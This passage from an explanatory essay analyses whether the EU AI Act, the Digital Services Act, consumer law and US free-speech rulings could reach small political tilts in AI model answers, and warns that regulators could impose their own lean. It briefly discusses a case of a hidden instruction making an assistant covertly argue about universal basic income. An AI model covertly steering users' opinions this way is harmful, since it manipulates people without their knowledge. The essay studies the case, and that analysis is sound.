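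The accidental tilt does not meet the other conditions. An individually acceptable answer is not deceptive, and nobody chose the order of its sentences to manipulate readers. It is also not subliminal, at least as the recital explains the word, with examples of sounds and images that people cannot perceive. Readers can see which group comes first, though they don't notice how the order affects their opinion. It would also be hard to argue that a slight change of emphasis appreciably impairs anyone's ability to decide.

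The hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income comes closer, because somebody wrote it to change people's minds without telling them. But it changed the answers of only about one user in a hundred, so a regulator might struggle to show that it impaired decisions or did significant harm.

In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission expects makers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. This covers the chatbot's own behavior as well as misuse by customers, so a company might have to act even if it never instructed its model to manipulate anyone. But an accurate answer does not count as manipulation just because it slightly favors one side.

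Consumer law may be more useful here, since the ban, according to the recital, complements the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices. A company that advertises balanced answers while it knows of a tilt may be misleading its customers. The wrong would be the advertisement, so nobody would have to prove that the tilt had changed a vote.

### The AI Act's systemic risks

The AI Act also requires companies to test the most powerful general-purpose models for systemic risks and to reduce those risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased outputs probably don't count as systemic risks, because the Act's examples include illegal, false or discriminatory content.

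The definition is wider than those examples. It includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, so, like the Digital Services Act, it doesn't require an identifiable victim. The official code of practice that companies can follow to comply, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks to assess. But the code describes this as "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which fits a covert campaign much better than an unintended result of training.

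Tsirtsis and colleagues also consider the list of high-risk systems, which includes AI intended to influence an election or people's votes. They think this category does not cover general-purpose assistants and editing tools, which have no such purpose, but suggest that evidence of an actual effect on votes might change this.

Of these laws, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act seems the most likely to cover a small tilt in accurate answers. It concerns the whole service and its future effects, regardless of intention. But whether it covers such a tilt will depend on how the Commission uses its discretion.

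### The power to define a tilt

That discretion is also the main reason to worry about using the law in this way. Whoever decides that a shift in opinion harms civic discourse has some power over which opinions prevail, and a regulator could cause a larger and more deliberate shift than the one it set out to remove. For example, a government that opposes rent control could dismiss a shift towards landlords as harmless and treat one towards tenants as a threat to democracy. It might never have to issue an order, since a company that depends on officials for contracts or permits may guess what they want.

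Supporters of regulation can answer that the company already has this power and that voters can't remove its managers. That is true, but users can switch to a competitor, whereas a government could impose the same lean on every assistant at once. The European rules offer some protection because Article 34 also lists negative effects on freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a company that suppressed accurate arguments to satisfy officials would be creating that risk while trying to reduce another.

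The danger of a rule depends largely on how much it leaves officials to decide. If the law only required companies to measure how their answers lean and publish the results, officials would not have to choose the correct position on rent control. Companies, researchers and campaigners on both sides could dispute the measurements in public. Somebody would still have to choose a baseline, but the law could require companies to report results against several, such as deliberative polls and equal approval from both sides.

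A rule requiring companies to vary which side comes first would also be fairly safe, since an auditor can check it by counting. It would remove the tilt in the rent-control case, which came mostly from the order. It would do little about a tilt that comes from the assistant's choice of facts, and a regulator who tried to correct that would have to say which facts voters ought to hear.

American courts would probably block a rule of that last kind. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled how far this protects an AI system's answers. Even if it does protect them, a state could still publish its own audit of the assistants its voters use, without ordering any company to change its assistant's answers.
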